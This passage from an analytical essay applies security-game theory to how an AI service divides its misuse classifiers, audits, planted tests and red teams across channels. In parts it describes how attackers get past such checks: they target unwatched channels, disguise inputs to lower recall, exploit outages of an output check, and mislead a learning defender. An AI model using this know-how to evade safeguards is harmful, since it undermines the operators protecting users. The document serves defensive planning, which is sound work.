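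Live speech leaves little time for checking. A service can withhold a written answer until a classifier has checked it, but a voice assistant that paused for long before each reply would be unpleasant to use. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so if a check runs three seconds behind the voice, the user hears about seven words before the system can stop. That delay is probably tolerable for long instructions, whose first few words are rarely useful, but less so when the harmful content is a name or an address.

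A shared check can also fail for every channel at once. Suppose one operator uses the input checks and an output check with a recall of 0.6, while another uses only an output check, with a recall of 0.907. If misses are independent, both operators limit the attacker's expected gain to 0.93 in normal operation. If a faulty update disables the output check and an attacker notices, the expected gain rises to 2.32 against the first operator and 10 against the second. If the check is down a tenth of the time and the attacker cannot tell when, the expected gain still rises to 1.07 against the first operator and 1.84 against the second.

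Barth and colleagues' rule for a single prize does not account for such failures, so an operator should keep the input checks even where the rule would drop them. Hausken (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, which models an attacker who must break through both a shared layer and an individual one. Both sides choose how much effort to spend on each layer. Under reasonable assumptions, the defender prefers two layers and the attacker prefers one.

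## Estimating the inputs to the model when undetected attacks leave no record

To divide its checks, an operator needs to know what a successful attack through each channel is worth and how often a check catches an attack. The basic game assumes both figures are known, but in practice the operator has to estimate them. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) points out that a computed strategy can only be as good as the game it is computed from.

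### Asking experts what attackers want

At Los Angeles airport, safety experts ultimately tied the values to the number of people an attack could kill, according to Perrault and colleagues. An AI operator can ask experts about harm in much the same way, but it is harder to judge how much an attack is worth to the attacker. Intelligence analysts struggle to put numbers on this because they usually don't know utility theory and have few past attacks to go by, according to *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*. In the paper's proposed method, analysts rank targets or types of attack instead. The method also allows for motives that the defender has not thought of.

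Rankings are easier to give than numerical values, but the same ranking can fit values that call for different coverage. In the running example, the order image, text, audio, video fits the assumed values of 10, 8, 6 and 4, but it also fits 10, 9, 8 and 7. With the second set, video should get about 10 percent of the coverage instead of none.

### If video is worth 8 instead of 4

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) warn in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* that the best coverage can be "extremely sensitive" to the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the operator in the running example believes that a successful video attack is worth 4, both to the attacker and in harm done, when the true figure is 8. The standard plan leaves video unwatched, so the attacker uses it and gains 8. With the right figure, the operator would have given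 video 27 percent of the coverage and held the attacker's gain to 5.81, which is 2.19 lower.

The opposite mistake adds much less loss. An operator who plans for 8 when the true value is 4 loses 5.81 instead of 5.11. The table compares four plans for an operator who knows only that the value is between 4 and 8. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best plan for the true value.

| Plan | Coverage of image / text / audio / video | Loss if video is worth 4 | Loss if video is worth 8 | Largest regret |
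|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 4 | 49 / 36 / 15 / 0 | 5.11 | 8.00 | 2.19 |
| Assume the midpoint, 6 | 46 / 33 / 10 / 10 | 5.37 | 7.16 | 1.36 |
| Assume 8 | 42 / 27 / 3 / 27 | 5.81 | 5.81 | 0.70 |
| Smallest possible regret | 44 / 30 / 6 / 21 | 5.64 | 6.34 | 0.53 |

The midpoint is a poor choice because errors on a lightly covered channel are so lopsided. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) found something similar in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, where planning on average values did poorly in every type of game they compared. They ask experts for a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, which they consider easier to give than a probability distribution. Their method then works as follows:

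1. For a given coverage, find the lowest and highest expected payoff the attacker could have at each target.
2. Take the largest of the lowest payoffs. The attacker is sure of getting at least this much.
3. Treat every target whose highest payoff reaches that level as a possible choice.
4. Choose the coverage that makes the worst of these possible attacks least harmful to the defender.

Under the standard plan, the attacker is sure of getting 5.11 but might get up to 8 from video, so it might choose video. In 200 random games, the defender did only slightly worse by planning for ranges of payoffs when the original payoffs turned out to be right.

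Nguyen and colleagues consider worst-case planning too cautious. In their example, one guard protects three targets, and the attacker's payoffs are almost unknown. At the first target, the defender loses 7 without a guard and 6 with one. A guard turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 5 at the second target, and a loss of 5 into a gain of 3 at the third. The worst-case plan always keeps the guard at the first target because the losses there are largest, although the guard hardly reduces them. The largest regret under this plan is 11. Dividing the guard's time among the targets 34, 44 and 22 percent reduces it to 6.2.

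They also suggest asking experts only about payoffs that could change the plan. An operator with the values in the running example just needs to know whether video is worth more than 5.11, since video would get no coverage at 1 or at 5.

### Misuse turns up where someone looks

Suppose that 100 attacks a month arrive through text and 100 through video, and that recall is 0.86 for text and 0.42 for video, as in the benchmark tests. The operator records 86 text attacks and 42 video attacks. If the operator started with an equal split and now divides monitoring in proportion to these counts, text gets 67 percent. If the number of attacks found also rises in proportion to the monitoring, text gets 81 percent after the second month and 97 percent after the fifth, although the attacks are still split equally between the two channels.

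Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such a loop can start from a very small difference. In their model, a police officer chooses between two areas each day by drawing a colored ball from an urn. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that color. When the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. When the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

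Reports from residents weaken the loop in this model but do not remove it. An AI operator may get few such reports, because attackers have no reason to report their successes and a fraud victim may not know that an AI system was involved. Researchers who study poaching have the same difficulty because animals are "silent victims", as *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) puts it.

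The standard correction divides each count by the chance of detection. Here 86 ÷ 0.86 and 42 ÷ 0.42 both give 100. If the operator checks only some inputs, the chance of detection is coverage multiplied by recall. Ensign and colleagues use a version of this correction that randomly discards a larger share of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas. In their simulations, the corrected urn model appeared to settle on the true crime rates.

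The correction works only if the operator knows the classifier's recall against its actual attackers. Suppose the attackers disguise their videos so well that recall is 0.10 instead of 0.42. The records then show 10 attacks, and dividing by 0.42 gives an estimate of 24 when there were 100. If the classifier recognizes none of the attacks, the estimate is zero whatever recall the operator assumes. Ensign and colleagues likewise warn that their remedy may fail if the crimes police discover do not reflect the true crime rates.

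### How poaching researchers handle missing records

Ranger patrols produce the same kind of incomplete record. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) reports that rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park logged 89,491 observations between 2010 and 2016, of which only 2,063 were of poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which describes the prediction model behind PAWS, treats the two kinds of entry differently because a snare proves that someone was poaching, while an entry with no snare may mean only that the rangers missed one. They are more likely to miss a snare if they spent little time in the area.

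The researchers therefore train several models on different subsets of the records and combine their predictions. Each subset includes every find but leaves out empty entries from patrols whose effort fell below a threshold, which rises from one model to the next. An AI operator could similarly give more weight to a clean result from a full human review than to one from a lightweight classifier.

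Xu and colleagues tested the predictions in rarely patrolled parts of two parks, without telling the rangers which areas the model rated as risky. Over four trials, rangers found poaching in 44 of 118 high-risk squares and 19 of 120 medium-risk ones. They found it in 3 of 23 low-risk squares at Murchison Falls in Uganda and in no low-risk squares at Srepok in Cambodia.

The Cambodian results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Srepok trial, effort per square was similar across the groups, and rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk ones. At Murchison Falls, rangers walked farther in each high-risk square than in each low-risk one, so they had more chance of finding something. In the first trial there, the high-risk group had fewer squares with finds per kilometer walked (6 in 72 kilometers) than the low-risk group (2 in 13).

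Another part of the system would be risky to copy. To make patrols more reliable, Xu and colleagues send rangers less often to squares where the prediction is uncertain. They report that this raises snare detection by 30 percent on average, but they got that figure by scoring the plans with their own model, not by testing them in the field. An AI operator who did the same would put the least monitoring on the channels it knew least about, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

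Finding misuse can also reduce it. *Game Theory on the Ground* reports less poaching after periods when rangers had found more illegal activity, probably because poachers notice missing snares more readily than passing patrols. A fall in detected misuse after a wave of bans could therefore reflect a real decline in misuse, not just attackers switching methods.

### Learning from the attacks themselves

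Instead of estimating values in advance, a defender could adjust its coverage after each attack. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) study this in *Commitment Without Regrets*. They measure regret as the difference between the defender's total payoff and what the best fixed plan would have earned against the same attackers. With T attacks, n targets and k types of attacker, their two methods keep regret to the order of

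- √(T n² k log nk), if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, and
- T^(2/3) n k (log nk)^(1/3), if the defender learns only which target was attacked.

In both cases, total regret grows more slowly than the number of attacks, T, so average regret per attack shrinks towards zero. In the second case, the defender sets aside a few randomly chosen rounds for experiments. In each one, it uses a particular coverage and notes whether the attacker chooses a particular target. From these results, it gradually works out how common each attacker type is.

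The guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the defender has a complete list of attacker types and their payoffs, and that every attacker sees the coverage and responds perfectly. Balcan and colleagues prove that without a limited list, no method can guarantee success. In their counterexample, the defender loses at least half a point more per attack than it would with the best fixed plan, no matter how long it learns. New methods of misuse keep appearing, so an AI operator's list won't stay complete for long.

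The defender must also see the attacks, including the successful ones. This assumption is reasonable for a bombed terminal, but the operator of an AI system usually doesn't notice a successful attack. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for several attackers at once, each striking a changing number of targets. The defender in this model needs to see only the combined result of each round, but that result includes the damage from successful attacks, and the two sides still know each other's payoffs.

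Learning is also slow. Chen and colleagues reduce regret to the order of √T and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general, which means that halving the guaranteed average regret takes four times as many attacks. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a bound for the game of Balcan and colleagues that is easier to put numbers into. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, average regret is at most

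2√(k/T).

With four types of attacker, reducing this to 0.05 takes 6,400 attacks. A service that sees 100 attempts at petty fraud a day would collect that many in 64 days, but for a grave harm that ten people a year attempt, it would take 640 years. These are worst-case guarantees, and learning might be faster in practice, but an average over thousands of attacks is of little use if the first successful attack is a catastrophe. For rare and grave harms, the operator has to rely mainly on expert judgment and tests.

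Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings present in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* a method with performance guarantees for a defender who starts without knowing the payoffs or how attackers behave. However, Gan and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can profit by responding as a different type of attacker would, so that a learning defender infers the wrong payoffs.

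### Random audits of unflagged traffic

An operator can estimate how much its classifiers miss by having people read a random sample of the inputs that nothing flagged. The size of the sample depends on how rare the missed attacks are. If the rate is p, the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is about

3/p.

The table continues the example with 100 attacks on each channel, but now the attacks arrive in a single day, among a million text inputs and 10,000 videos.

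| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 14 | 58 |
| Expected finds in a sample of 1,000 | 0.014 | 5.8 |
| Sample for a 95% chance of at least one find | 214,000 | about 500 |
| Sample to estimate the missed attacks to within 20% | 6.9 million | 16,500 |

Audits therefore work best on a channel with little traffic and a weak classifier, which is also where the operator most needs them. If an audit of 1,000 videos found six attacks, that would imply that recall on video was between about 24 and 66 percent. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that recall is lower on video than the benchmark suggests it is on text. An audit of 1,000 text messages would almost certainly find nothing, and the operator still couldn't rule out 3,000 missed attacks a day.

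If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 percent of harmless cases, as in the earlier example, an audit of 1,000 videos produces about ten false finds and six real ones, so here too every apparent find needs a second reviewer.

The operator can make an audit more efficient by sampling more heavily among inputs that scored just below the threshold, then counting each attack found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose that the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged text messages contain 10 of the 14 missed attacks. A sample of 1,000 from that group would find one on average, compared with 0.014 for a sample of the same size from all unflagged text. But the other four attacks, which the classifier scored as entirely harmless, would be no easier to find, so some of the sample should always come from low-scoring inputs.

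Choosing what to audit at random keeps audits unpredictable and lets the operator estimate how many attacks it missed. The operator should count attacks it finds in audits separately from ordinary incidents. Otherwise, a channel will look more dangerous just because it was audited more.

Auditing for missed attacks intrudes heavily on privacy. To find one, reviewers would have to read about 71,000 private text messages, or watch about 170 videos, from people nobody had reason to suspect. Removing names and account details reduces the intrusion, as does screening the sample with a stronger classifier and sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. However, that classifier may miss the same attacks as the one it is checking. Reading single messages instead of whole conversations also protects privacy, but it hides attacks that are recognizable only in context. For text, the loss of privacy alone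 makes a large human audit hard to justify.

### Planted tests, bounties and paid testers

Planting test cases takes much less work. Staff send their own harmful inputs through the live system and count how many the checks catch. Because staff know how many they sent, 200 planted videos are enough to estimate a recall of 42 percent to within about seven percentage points. Planted cases can also show whether reviewers get to a flag in time, and reading them invades nobody's privacy. But like any fixed test set, planted cases will probably overstate recall.

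A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, brings in ideas that staff would not have had. But the number of reports depends on the size of the reward, which channels the rules include and what the participants enjoy. If most of them prefer to type, text will look like the weakest channel. The operator also doesn't see how many people tried and failed, so having no reports for a channel may mean that it is secure or that nobody looked.

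Findings from paid attackers, usually called red teams, have the same bias, but the operator can record the hours they spend on each channel. Suppose they find ten weaknesses in 1,000 hours on text and two in 50 hours on video. Text has the higher count, but the rate per hour is four times as high for video. This is the same correction as for detection bias, except that it divides by effort instead of recall. It can't correct for differences in skill, which mattered in Anthropic's tests.

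An operator can estimate recall by combining two sources, even if both are incomplete. Biologists use a similar method to count animals: they catch and mark some, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If a classifier finds 42 video attacks, a separate source such as victims' reports finds 30, and 13 are on both lists, the estimated total is 42 × 30 ÷ 13, or about 97. This assumes that the sources are independent. If both mostly catch the obvious cases and 25 are on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 50, and the operator again overestimates recall.

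### Which unknown does more damage

The model assumes that the operator knows the values, which is not true for AI misuse, but the operator can plan for a range of values instead. In the example, this kept the largest regret to 0.53, even though the value of video might have been twice the original guess.

Errors in recall matter more than errors in the value of an attack. When every input is screened, the attacker's expected gain is v(1 − recall), so undervaluing an attack by 20 percent understates the gain by 20 percent. But if recall on text is 0.76 instead of 0.86, the gain rises from 1.12 to 1.92, or by 71 percent. Such an error matters more the better the classifier seems to be. For example, a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the gain. The error is also hard to notice, because lower recall means fewer recorded attacks. An operator with rough values and untested recall figures should probably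 spend its next week planting test cases in each channel rather than asking experts to refine their scores.
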